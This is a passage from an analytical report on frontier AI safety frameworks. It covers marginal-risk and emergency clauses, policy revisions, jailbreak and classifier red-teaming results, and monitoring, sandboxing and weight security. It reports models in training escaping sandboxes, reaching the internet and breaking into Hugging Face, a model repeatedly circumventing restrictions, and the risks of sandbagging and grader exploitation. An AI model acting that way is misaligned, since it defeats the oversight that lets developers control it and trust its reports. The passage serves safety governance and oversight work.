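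But the rival could make the same argument about Alder. Once both models are available, withdrawing just one leaves the added chance at one in 5,000, while withdrawing both removes it. Each company can truthfully say that its own model makes no difference to the risk, even though together they have created a risk twenty times the limit Alder's developer set for itself.

In practice, the models may not be interchangeable, since an attacker who fails to jailbreak one may succeed with another. Suppose a determined attacker has a 10% chance of getting past each company's safeguards, independently of the others. A second company then adds nine percentage points to the attacker's overall chance of success, because its model matters only in the 90% of cases where the first attempt fails. More generally, if the chance for each company is *p*, the *n*th company adds *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), and the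 total is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Models available | Added by the newest model, in percentage points | Attacker's total chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0% |
| 2 | 9.0 | 19.0% |
| 3 | 8.1 | 27.1% |
| 5 | 6.6 | 41.0% |
| 10 | 3.9 | 65.1% |

Each new company adds less to the attacker's chance of success than the one before it, so a rule that allowed each company to add ten percentage points would permit all their releases. By the tenth release, the attacker would succeed about two times in three.

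If one jailbreak works on every model, however, an attacker who can break one can break them all, so each additional model adds very little risk. The marginal-risk argument is therefore strongest when every company's safeguards have the same weakness, which is itself a cause for concern.

A developer might also judge the increase as a share of the existing risk. OpenAI doesn't define a "meaningful" increase, so suppose that anything up to 10% doesn't count. If the starting risk is *R* and each of *n* releases raises it by 10%, the risk afterwards is *R* × 1.1^*n*. After eight releases it has more than doubled, although no company has broken the rule. The permitted addition also grows with each release, because each company measures against a total that includes earlier additions.

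OpenAI's promise to stay safer than the rival prevents part of this. If the rival's safeguards stop only half of the attacks its model would otherwise make possible, OpenAI's must stop more than half. But the same promise would let Alder's developer reduce its protection from 98% to 60%. Alder's added risk would then rise from one in 250,000 to one in 12,500, before allowing for attackers who would have used the rival anyway. A third company could cite the same rival and choose 55%, and every company could move towards the worst competitor's level without quite reaching it.

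To stop total risk from growing, the companies would have to measure it against a fixed starting point and count everyone's additions together. No developer can do that alone, since it knows too little about the others and can't tell them how much risk each may add. Anthropic recommends that third parties judge the safety arguments of all the relevant developers. A third party in that role could set a limit for the whole industry, but it would still have to decide whose model to refuse when another release would exceed the limit.

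### Emergency clauses

A developer that uses a marginal-risk clause argues that releasing its model would do little harm, while one that uses an emergency clause argues that stopping would do more harm than continuing.

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic said it could envisage substantially loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, if AI would help defend against it. The company would do so only in consultation with governments, and it would tell the public how it was compromising on safety.

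Anthropic's definition of an emergency was narrower than METR's clause about dangerous scaling by rivals. An ordinary competitor's plan to launch next month could fit METR's clause but would not be an emergency under Anthropic's definition.

Such a clause is hard to test in advance because the emergency would be unlike anything that has happened. It's also easy to believe that a competitor is reckless. If two companies each believed this of the other, both could invoke the clause, and each would see the other's acceleration as proof that it had been right. Consulting governments offers some protection, since intelligence agencies may know more than a company does about a foreign training programme. But a government that wanted to win the AI race might encourage companies to invoke the clause.

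OpenAI's and xAI's current provisions for urgent situations let them respond to danger faster, but neither permits the company to release a model that has failed its requirements. OpenAI's "fast-track" lets its Safety Advisory Group process a report urgently when a risk of severe harm develops quickly, but it doesn't waive any safeguards. xAI may temporarily shut down a system if leaving it running would "materially and unjustifiably" make a risk more likely.

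### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The pledge's main text did not depend on what competitors did, though a footnote made an exception concerning them. Version 3 of the policy made competitors a central consideration. Anthropic now promises to delay a model only in two situations, and only if the model is "highly capable".

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

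Anthropic will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong safety argument. The delay lasts until Anthropic reduces overall risk at least as much as those competitors do. If one competitor has a better mitigation that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

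Many plausible situations fall under neither promise. For example, if Anthropic has one careful competitor and one careless one, both close behind, it has no clear lead and its competitors aren't all safe. Anthropic also expects to often lack the information to tell whether a promise applies, in which case it will use its judgement. Because both promises require clear or strong evidence, uncertainty tends to leave the company free to continue.

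The definition of "highly capable" narrows the promises further. A model qualifies only if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. That could happen if the model replaces all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic sees AI progress double in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Alder's biological danger would not qualify it. For a model like Alder, Anthropic plans to maintain or strengthen its existing protections. It expects them to remain adequate but says it can't guarantee this.

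Anthropic made the change because of a collective action problem, since the danger to society depends on what every developer does. It argued that if it paused while others continued without strong mitigations, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier, and the world might end up less safe than if it had continued. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

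Critics replied that Anthropic could have made the promise conditional from the start if that was what it meant. In their view, the old policy was clearly written as unconditional and people relied on it, so the change is more than a clarification, even if it is sensible.

The argument about falling behind is reasonable, but it depends on Anthropic being safer than the companies that would take its place. Staff at a rival laboratory can also believe that theirs is the safer company. Developers with good intentions could therefore all keep racing, each because it trusts itself more than the others.

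A conditional promise can still help. A competitor that wants stricter standards but fears adopting them alone has more reason to do so if it knows Anthropic will match them. For that to work, one company has to move first and show convincing evidence of its safety, because if every company with a safety framework promised to be careful only once the others were, they could all keep their promises without doing anything.

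In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it could pause whenever it thought fit, even if the policy did not require it to, and it later postponed training its next model. But a company can pause without a policy, so a policy is useful when it requires a pause the company would rather avoid.

### Changing the rule before the model arrives

A developer that changes a requirement before releasing a model doesn't need an exception, because the model then complies with the new wording. The timing of a change therefore matters, as it did when Anthropic changed its security standard in May 2025.

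The ASL-3 Security Standard was the set of protections that Anthropic required for model weights at certain capability thresholds. The earlier wording excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people Anthropic had to defend against. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. The standard therefore no longer required Anthropic to defend against a skilled engineer who decided to steal a model for money, or an employee without exceptional skills whom a foreign government had recruited.

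Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections in place.

Anthropic called the change a minor revision and explained it in the changelog. Its biological concern was that many people would use a model without safeguards, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so Anthropic thought employees added little to the risk. For models that could automate AI research, it worried mainly about sabotage by the model itself, which doesn't require theft.

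The reasoning about AI research seems sound. The biological argument is weaker, because the number of possible thieves doesn't determine how many people end up with the model. A single employee who put the weights online could give everyone an unguarded model. Anthropic could answer that such an employee is unlikely, but that is different from claiming that theft would matter little.

Anthropic's stated reasons also include no new evidence, and it had issued the previous version of the policy only six weeks earlier. That doesn't prove that it changed the standard in order to pass, since its staff may have first examined the wording closely while preparing a model for release. The timing does raise the question of whether Anthropic's security would have met the old standard, and an outsider can't tell from the changelog.

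Anthropic has also revised a threshold as its models approached it. On 10 February 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. For a model over that threshold, the policy then in force required Anthropic to make a case identifying the main risks from misalignment and explaining how it had mitigated them. Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3 two weeks later, then revised the threshold's definition in April and again in July.

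The July revision considered a case in which AI tools dramatically speed up research but other obstacles slow it by as much, leaving the overall pace of progress unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not count as the "dramatic acceleration" in its definition, because the trend might well continue as before. That reading is coherent for a threshold meant to detect runaway progress. But the threshold also determines which models are "highly capable", so the revision narrowed the circumstances in which Anthropic's remaining promises to delay could apply.

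Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold. It had promised such reports months earlier because it did not want to rely entirely on a subjective judgement. A company trying only to avoid its own rules would have had little reason to promise or publish them.

Other developers have both loosened and tightened their frameworks. In April 2026, Meta dropped its requirement to stop at the critical level and changed the response at its high level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". But the same revision made it easier for a model to count as dangerous and added loss of control to the dangers Meta tracks. OpenAI responded to Astra by adding a requirement. The monitoring that Constantin describes made training more expensive, so OpenAI was not changing that rule to make the model easier to approve.

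A developer could remove most of the suspicion by assessing any model already in testing under both the old wording and the new. If Alder passed both, the date of the amendment wouldn't matter. If it passed only the new one, the developer would have to defend the difference. A waiting period before an amendment takes effect would have a similar effect. Anthropic currently promises to record what changed and to publish the new policy on or before the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give advance notice. Its board must approve the change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Meta promises to publish a justification with each update.

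### Has a developer ever used an exception?

There is no well-known case of a developer formally invoking a marginal-risk or emergency clause. OpenAI would have to announce its use of the clause, so its silence is some evidence that it hasn't used it. Its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra also suggests that it hasn't. The silence is weaker evidence of how much OpenAI has considered competitors' deployments in its ordinary decisions. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model released in February 2026, was about whether a requirement applied at all.

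The closest thing to a published list of exceptions is an October 2024 review in which Anthropic reported four ways it had fallen short of its first policy. It finished one set of evaluations three days late. It replaced the tasks that the policy specified for testing autonomy, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. Its tests in one area weren't designed to show the required safety margin, which was that a sixfold increase in scale would not take a model across a threshold.

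Anthropic found that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. It then extended the three-month testing interval to six months, clarified the rule about tasks and replaced the fixed safety margin with a more general requirement. In effect, the company gave itself permission after the fact. Still, the public knows about the shortfalls only because Anthropic looked for them and published the result, and a company that never checked its own compliance would appear to have a better record.

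The main frameworks differ in what they would disclose, and none sets an end date for an exception.

| Framework | How the developer can proceed | What it must disclose | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Lower its safeguards because of a rival's model | The adjustment, and information showing that its safeguards are still stronger | None |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Rely on a marginal-risk argument | The comparison with competitors and its part in the decision | None, but a new Risk Report is due every three to six months |
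| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Depart from the mitigations in its last Risk Report | Noteworthy departures, generally in a later report | None |
| Meta, version 2 | Limit security at the critical level to what is "commercially practicable" | An overview of its approach to securing the weights | None |
| xAI, June 2026 | No exception clause, but it may change its approach | No disclosure specific to exceptions | Not applicable |

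Anthropic's rule on departures would probably matter most often. Suppose the model screening Alder's conversations breaks down, and the developer keeps Alder running for ten days while engineers repair the screening model. Under a rule like Anthropic's, the developer could do this and report it later. Anthropic says it should make a strong attempt to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk, but it explicitly excludes temporary ones and doesn't say how long a temporary change can last. Each Risk Report may also describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. A failure that began the day after that date might therefore not appear in a report for about seven months, by which time the developer could have released another model.

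## What mitigations are offered, and how well do they work?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts safeguards by the claim each one supports. If the model that screens Alder's conversations broke down for ten days, the danger would depend on which other safeguards kept malicious users from getting the weapons advice, and this sorting makes that easier to work out. Against malicious users, a developer can claim that the model won't help them, that monitoring will catch them before they do much harm, or that they can't get access. Against a misaligned model, meaning one that acts on aims its developer didn't intend, the developer can claim that the model lacks the ability to do the harm, that training has made it safe, that a monitor will catch it, or that it can't escape. The framework lists controls against theft of the model's weights separately.

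OpenAI wants each plausible known route to severe harm to be covered by at least one of these claims. One claim can be enough for a route, so the strength of the evidence for each claim matters.

### Refusals and filters

Developers train a model to refuse by showing it dangerous requests paired with refusals and rewarding it when it declines similar requests. A well-disguised request may still get an answer, so developers add classifiers, such as the model that screens Alder's conversations. If refusals stop 80% of dangerous requests and a classifier stops 90% of the rest, 2% get through. That would give Alder its 98%, provided the same trick doesn't get past both.

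Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of such classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu et al., 2025) describes classifiers trained on examples that language models wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Anthropic then invited outsiders to attack a guarded version of its Claude model. It gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But this version was impractical for a product because it refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

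The researchers' second version was practical to deploy. It refused 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary users' requests than the unguarded model did, and it used 23.7% more computing power. On 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts, the success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. Anthropic opened this version to the public for a week in February 2025, and four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 3,000 hours of testing without a success were on the earlier version, which was less practical to deploy.

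In the later *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026), a lightweight classifier checked all traffic and passed only suspicious exchanges to one that needed more computation. Together with other savings, this reduced computation to a fortieth of what the paper's baseline classifier used, and the system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

Even at that rate, if people have ten million harmless conversations with Alder every day, the classifier will wrongly block 5,000 of them. Virologists and security engineers will probably be affected most, because their legitimate work looks most like an attack. A developer can reduce these errors by making the classifier less sensitive, but it will then miss more real attacks.

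The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures safeguards by the effort experts need to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. Testers took about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one. They found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.

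Whether seven hours is a lot depends on the attacker. It's a serious obstacle for an amateur, who would need much longer than the Institute's specialists and might lose the account before succeeding, but it's one day's work for a well-funded group. Once somebody posts a working jailbreak online, others can use it without repeating that work until the developer patches it.

Red-teaming can reveal that a safeguard is weak but can't prove that it is strong, because a failed attack shows only that those testers didn't get through with the time and techniques they had. The result is more informative when the testers are at least as skilled as the attackers the developer is worried about, and when they attack the entire product. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, explains in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) that developers test safeguards separately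 to find which part is weak, and together to find problems between parts that work well alone.

A developer could also try to ensure that the model lacks dangerous knowledge. It can filter the training data, or use "unlearning", which is further training to remove specific knowledge from a finished model. If this works, an attacker who jailbreaks the model gains much less. But a thorough filter would also remove much of what makes Alder valuable for vaccine research. A model may also work out the missing facts from harmless material, or get them from a document that the attacker pastes into the conversation. The Forum warns that a small amount of further training may restore unlearned knowledge. It said in June 2025 that developers were relying more on protections applied after deployment, which they could implement and assess more reliably.

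### Catching misuse in time

Monitoring can prevent harm even after the model has given a dangerous answer. Building a biological weapon takes months, and the builder may keep returning to Alder with questions such as why a culture has died. If the developer notices the pattern in the second week, it can ban the user and alert the police long before there is a weapon. Monitoring is less useful against a hacker who needs one working piece of code, because the attack may be under way before a reviewer opens the conversation.

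The evidence should therefore include how quickly the developer acts, as well as how much it notices. OpenAI suggests measuring the share of harmful requests that monitors catch, the share of alarms that are correct, and how promptly staff respond to alarms. Real attacks are so rare that most alarms will be false. Suppose ten of Alder's daily conversations come from people seeking weapons advice, and the classifier flags eight of them along with the 5,000 harmless ones. Only about one alarm in 626 is real. Banning everyone flagged would lose the developer thousands of honest customers a day, and sending every alarm to a human reviewer would require a large staff.

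Reviewing several conversations together helps, because an attacker might divide a project among several accounts so that no single request looks alarming. After release, OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to search for misuse, and they can combine information from several accounts. They also look for attempts to copy the model's abilities.

A developer can't learn from its own records how much misuse it has missed. If Alder's monitors catch forty people in a year, the true number may be forty-one or four hundred. Having testers pose as attackers gives a better estimate, but only for the kinds of attack the testers thought to imitate.

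### Choosing the users

A developer can instead offer the dangerous abilities only to people it has reason to trust. It might verify identities, start with existing customers, or give vetted specialists a less restricted version. OpenAI does this with Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders, and Rosalind, its model for life scientists. These programmes reduce false refusals, because a vaccine laboratory can get help that a public classifier would block.

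This protection depends on the developer's judgement of people rather than on recognising disguised requests, so better jailbreaks don't weaken it directly. Suppose Alder's developer approves 500 laboratories with twenty users each. It has vetted the laboratories, but it is trusting 10,000 people to use the model responsibly and keep their passwords safe. One stolen account would give an outsider the less restricted version.

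As evidence for this claim, OpenAI lists gradual release to larger groups while it watches carefully for abuse. Gradual release can reveal a bad vetting process if abuse is frequent. But it provides little evidence about a rare attacker who behaves normally for a year, and each expansion adds people who differ from those the developer has already observed.

### Can the model itself be trusted?

A developer doesn't need to build safeguards to claim that a model can't cause a catastrophe by itself, and OpenAI lists none under this heading. The evidence comes from tests of whether the model can carry out long tasks without human direction. If Alder can't follow a plan for more than an hour, it is unlikely to be able to run a month-long cyberattack.

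Progress in AI is more certain to undermine this claim than any of the others, because companies are trying to build models that can work alone for longer. The claim also assumes that the model did its best in the test. OpenAI calls it "sandbagging" when a model performs differently in safety tests than it would under real conditions. OpenAI proposes either finding a way of testing that overcomes the problem or assuming that the model has the highest ability the results allow.

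Once a model is capable enough, the developer needs evidence that it is aligned. Much of the work is fixing the incentives in training. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader rewards the model for completing tasks, so a model that finds a way to cheat the grader is rewarded for it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines recommend checking the training data for loopholes and adjusting graders to penalise attempts to exploit them. They also recommend never showing graders the model's written reasoning. A model penalised for writing down a plan to cheat could learn to cheat without writing the plan down, and the developer would lose its best warning of cheating.

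To test alignment, researchers put the model in situations where it could gain by misbehaving, and they search records of real use for signs of deception. Both kinds of evidence have a statistical limit. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each task, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* of about 3/*n*. So even after 10,000 clean tests, Alder might misbehave in as many as 3 tasks in 10,000. At a million tasks a day, that would be 300 incidents. Most would be trivial, but the tests wouldn't identify the serious ones.

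The calculation also assumes that Alder behaves the same way in tests as in real work. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it, so OpenAI recommends tracking how often models recognise tests and setting a level at which the developer must stop.

Outsiders have begun to examine this evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will look for models that covertly work against their developers. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims Apollo will assess: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The claims complement each other well, because training records might reveal subversive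 intentions that a model hid in every test. Apollo has six people and four months for the work. OpenAI may remove confidential information from the reports, but it may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

### Watching and confining the model

A developer that can't be sure a model is aligned can monitor what the model does and limit what it can access. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring that OpenAI expanded after the Hugging Face incident. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and everything that led up to them. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the responsible teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity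 unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI's monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for inference (producing a model's output), but only for the inference it monitors, and the figure varies considerably between workloads. If inference accounts for half of the computing in Alder's training run, monitoring all of it would make the whole run about 10% more expensive. That is a lot of money but probably not enough to make a company give up a model.

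Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a test in which OpenAI replayed the activity from the Hugging Face incident with the new monitoring in place. The monitoring raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about the attack when it ran the test, and the recorded agents couldn't adapt to the new monitoring.

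A real incident on 20 September is better evidence, and in it the detection worked better than the response. A model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alarm three minutes later. But OpenAI stopped the job only after two and a half hours, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). That was well over the 30 minutes OpenAI had set in August for its most serious alarms, though the article doesn't give this alarm's priority.

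OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop a model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job now has an ID, which a central service called Control Room checks whenever the job asks a model for output. If someone has cancelled the job, Control Room refuses the request, and the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests. It can stop a job even if the researcher hasn't written an off switch into the code. But the 35 seconds begin when the system receives the instruction to stop, so Control Room doesn't shorten the delay if a team spends two hours deciding. OpenAI now pauses work automatically when monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet, so nobody has to make that decision in the clearest cases.

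In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi accepts monitoring as an extra layer, but not as a medium- or long-term solution for models that keep trying to escape and keep getting better at it. He is discussing an internal OpenAI model that repeatedly got around its restrictions to finish its tasks. His objection seems right if the developer only blocks each new trick as it appears. Monitoring can do more if the developer uses what it finds to correct the training, and thezvi agrees that this can work. The number of attempts should then fall over time. If it rose instead, the developer would have a reason to stop, even if the monitor caught every attempt.

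Confinement limits the damage when a model misbehaves and nobody notices in time. A developer runs the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't reach the internet or other systems, and withholds passwords it doesn't need. Testers then try to break out. OpenAI also proposes "canary evaluations", which test the model against versions of the real controls that are easier to exploit. If the model can't escape these, it's unlikely to escape the real ones, and if it can, the developer finds out before the real controls fail.

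The Hugging Face incident showed that confidence in a sandbox can be misplaced. OpenAI concluded that isolation alone can't contain highly capable models, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) notes that the company doesn't claim its new barriers are impossible to breach. Confinement also makes a model less useful. Alder could safely design experiments in a sealed environment, but someone would have to copy out its results and order the materials.

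### Guarding the weights

Refusals and monitoring don't stop a thief who copies the weights. To secure models that reach High, OpenAI requires that employees get only the access their jobs need, that more than one person approve changes to critical infrastructure, and that staff watch for intrusions around the clock. OpenAI also runs simulated attacks and has outside auditors check its controls.

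An audit can show that these controls exist and that people follow them, but not how likely a foreign intelligence service is to get past them. The absence of a known theft proves little, because a careful thief would leave the original files in place. OpenAI's lists of safeguards against misuse and misalignment include possible measures of how well each safeguard works, while its security list mainly describes good practice.

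Employees are a particular problem because they already have access to the models. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* points out that researchers often test versions of a model without the guardrails of the public release. A malicious employee with such a version wouldn't need a jailbreak to misuse it.

Whether Alder stays under its risk threshold can depend on the chance of theft. Suppose the estimated risk of one in 250,000 a year covers only people who use the product, and that a stolen copy would add the full unprotected risk of one in 5,000. If the chance of theft is one in 50 a year, theft adds another one in 250,000, which doubles the total but keeps it below the limit of one in 100,000. If the chance is one in 20, theft adds one in 100,000, which equals the limit by itself and puts the total 40% over. Better refusals wouldn't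 reduce the risk from theft.

### Which protections last

Most of these mitigations work only while the developer runs the model on its own computers, where it can screen every conversation, ban users, quickly install a better classifier or withdraw the model. If the developer publishes the weights, or someone steals them, anyone who has them can run the model without classifiers or monitoring and can train away the refusals. Data filtering lasts longer than a classifier because they can't switch it off, but they can still teach the model the missing material or supply it in a prompt.

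Evidence from a hosted service therefore doesn't apply to a published model. If 3,000 hours of attacks had failed against Alder's classifiers, that would not show how safe Alder would be if anyone could download it. A developer that wanted to publish the weights would have to test a version that skilled people had spent time retraining for harmful work.

Someone can also copy a model's abilities without taking the file, by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that the new model can acquire dangerous skills without the safeguards, possibly even from harmless answers about programming. The original model's hidden reasoning is the most valuable material for a copier, and OpenAI tries to protect it. In an internal test, automated attackers recovered it 54.0% of the time from an earlier model and 0.2% of the time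 from a later one with updated safeguards. However, a copier can still train on the ordinary answers that customers see.

Hosted protections can also weaken while the model stays the same. A red team tests a safeguard against the techniques known at the time, but attackers keep inventing new ones and getting more capable AI tools. OpenAI treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. The same caution should apply to safeguards. A safeguard that takes seven hours of expert effort to defeat at launch may later take less, so the developer needs to repeat the test.

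OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they grow more capable, according to the Greek site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI hopes that defences will improve at the same rate, and it expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. That could work, since a monitor can improve along with the model it watches, but the company's safety would then depend on the alignment of the models doing this work.

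### From training to public release

In November 2026 OpenAI described four layers of protection: alignment, confinement, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring with a response. If one layer fails, the others should prevent the harm, limit it or alert someone who can. The developer has to change how much it relies on each layer as a model moves through the stages towards release.

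| Stage | Where the model works | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated systems without live internet access | Confinement and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' everyday work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Many outside users, tasks and environments | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

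During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. A model in training hasn't finished its safety training, and it may take huge numbers of actions that no person reviews. Research can also involve far more agents than ordinary use, such as the 10,000 that OpenAI used on a famous math problem. OpenAI therefore restricts the model's permissions with a sandbox, separates its work from the underlying computer with a virtual machine, and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet with a network boundary. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break through these barriers. After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

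Internal deployment removes much of that confinement. Employees want a model that can read their messages and edit their code, and OpenAI calls this a major change in risk because the model's actions now directly affect the company's systems. Before internal deployment, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it, partly by replaying records of real programming work. The same classifiers against biological and cyber misuse apply to employees and the public. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI still monitors all of the model's output at this stage, especially for attempts to send confidential data outside the company.

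OpenAI's evidence on alignment has to be strongest when a model moves from research to internal use. During research, a sandbox protects the company if the model's training has gone wrong, but after the move the company relies much more on the training having gone right. The model itself hasn't changed, so only the test results can justify the extra trust. Misplaced trust could also be hard to undo, because a misaligned model with access to source code might weaken the systems that OpenAI uses to monitor it.

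Once OpenAI releases a model publicly, it has to protect against people who are trying to make the model cause harm. It attacks its safeguards again, has outsiders test its most capable models, and reviews the alarms from internal use for changes in behaviour. Its classifiers now have to screen use by millions of strangers, rather than by employees whom the company could identify and question. Months of quiet internal use are reasonable evidence that the model doesn't misbehave on its own in that kind of work. They are much weaker evidence that its refusals will hold up against a determined attacker, since few employees had reason to attack them.

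## How does a developer decide that the remaining risk is low enough?

By the time Alder is ready for release, its developer has plenty of evidence but no single measure of the risk. It knows how many hours the red team needed to get past the filters, that the monitor caught some of the testers' fake accounts, and that months of internal use passed without incident. Someone has to decide from this evidence whether to release the model. Suppose for now that Alder belongs to OpenAI, whose Preparedness Framework sets out who does what and in what order.

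### From threat model to decision

The developer starts before Alder exists, with a threat model that describes who might use an AI model to cause severe harm and how. OpenAI keeps one for each danger it tracks, and its Safety Advisory Group approves them. For biological weapons at the High level, the attackers are novices with basic technical training who want to make a known biological agent. The choice of attacker affects every later step, because safeguards that stop a novice may not stop a trained virologist.

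Once OpenAI has trained Alder, staff run automated tests on it. OpenAI has already chosen the scores that would suggest a model has crossed the threshold. The biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to the release of the agent. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report, and the Safety Advisory Group decides whether Alder has crossed the threshold. If the group isn't sure, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts.

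If Alder has crossed the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report, in which they present the evidence for each safeguard, assess the residual risk, and note any important gaps. OpenAI doesn't prescribe a form for the assessment, so staff could write "one in 250,000 a year" or "low".

The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones or a more limited release. It has no option to refuse outright, though repeatedly finding the safeguards insufficient would amount to refusal. OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

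The chief executive or their delegate then decides whether to accept the residual risk. They can do so without the group's participation, since OpenAI specifies that the group can't "filibuster". The company's leadership also appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who has the final say within it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions. Alder therefore needs only one person's approval, and only the board can overrule that person.

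Two things can reopen the decision. If OpenAI starts letting customers fine-tune Alder or publishes its weights, the model needs a new review because the old reports may no longer apply. OpenAI also promises that if it finds reasonable evidence after release that a safeguard isn't working, it will check the evidence and review whether its protections are still sufficient, but it doesn't promise to withdraw Alder in the meantime.

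Google gives committees a more formal role. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on the forum LessWrong, quotes Google's rule that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. Google names three internal councils as examples. Under this rule, the councils approve the plan, whereas OpenAI's group only makes recommendations. But Google doesn't specify which council must act, and approving a response plan isn't the same as approving a release. OpenAI's arrangement at least makes clear who is responsible if the decision turns out badly.

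### How much must the mitigations remove?

Alder's developer limited the risk that its model could add. A developer could instead set a ceiling on the total risk, including attacks that would happen without its model. In a second invented example, the developer of a model called Birch sets that ceiling at a 1.5% chance of severe harm in a given year. The chance is 1% without Birch and 5% with Birch and no mitigations.

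Without mitigations, Birch adds four percentage points of risk, but the ceiling allows an increase of only half a point. The mitigations must therefore remove 3.5 of the four points, or 87.5% of the added risk. In general, the required reduction is 1 − (*C* − *B*)/(*U* − *B*), where *B* is the risk without the model, *U* is the risk with the unmitigated model and *C* is the ceiling.

If the mitigations remove 80% of the added risk, 0.8 points remain. The total is then 1.8%, and Birch fails. If they remove 95%, only 0.2 points remain, so the total is 1.2% and Birch passes.

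Suppose the evidence supports only a range of 80% to 95%. The total is then between 1.2% and 1.8%, and the developer doesn't know whether Birch is over the ceiling. The middle of the range, 87.5%, puts the total at 1.5%, so a developer that goes by the average would conclude that Birch just passes. If every figure in the range is equally likely, that conclusion has a 50% chance of being wrong. A developer that requires Birch to pass even at 80% would hold it back. Two companies could therefore have the same ceiling and the same evidence and make opposite decisions. To prevent this, the ceiling needs a rule about uncertainty, such as requiring 95% confidence that the total is below 1.5%.

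The more cautious developer could run more tests. If these narrowed the range to between 88% and 95%, Birch would pass. The developer could also release Birch only to vetted customers. If vetting lowered the unmitigated risk from 5% to 3.5%, other mitigations that removed 80% of the added risk would bring the total to exactly 1.5%. But the developer couldn't count vetting again as part of the 80%.

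A ceiling on total risk also means that a developer may need stronger mitigations after a careless rival's release. If that release raises the risk without Birch from 1% to 1.2%, and Birch still adds four percentage points before mitigations, Birch's mitigations must remove 92.5% of the added risk. Under a marginal-risk clause, the developer might be allowed to weaken its protections after the same release.

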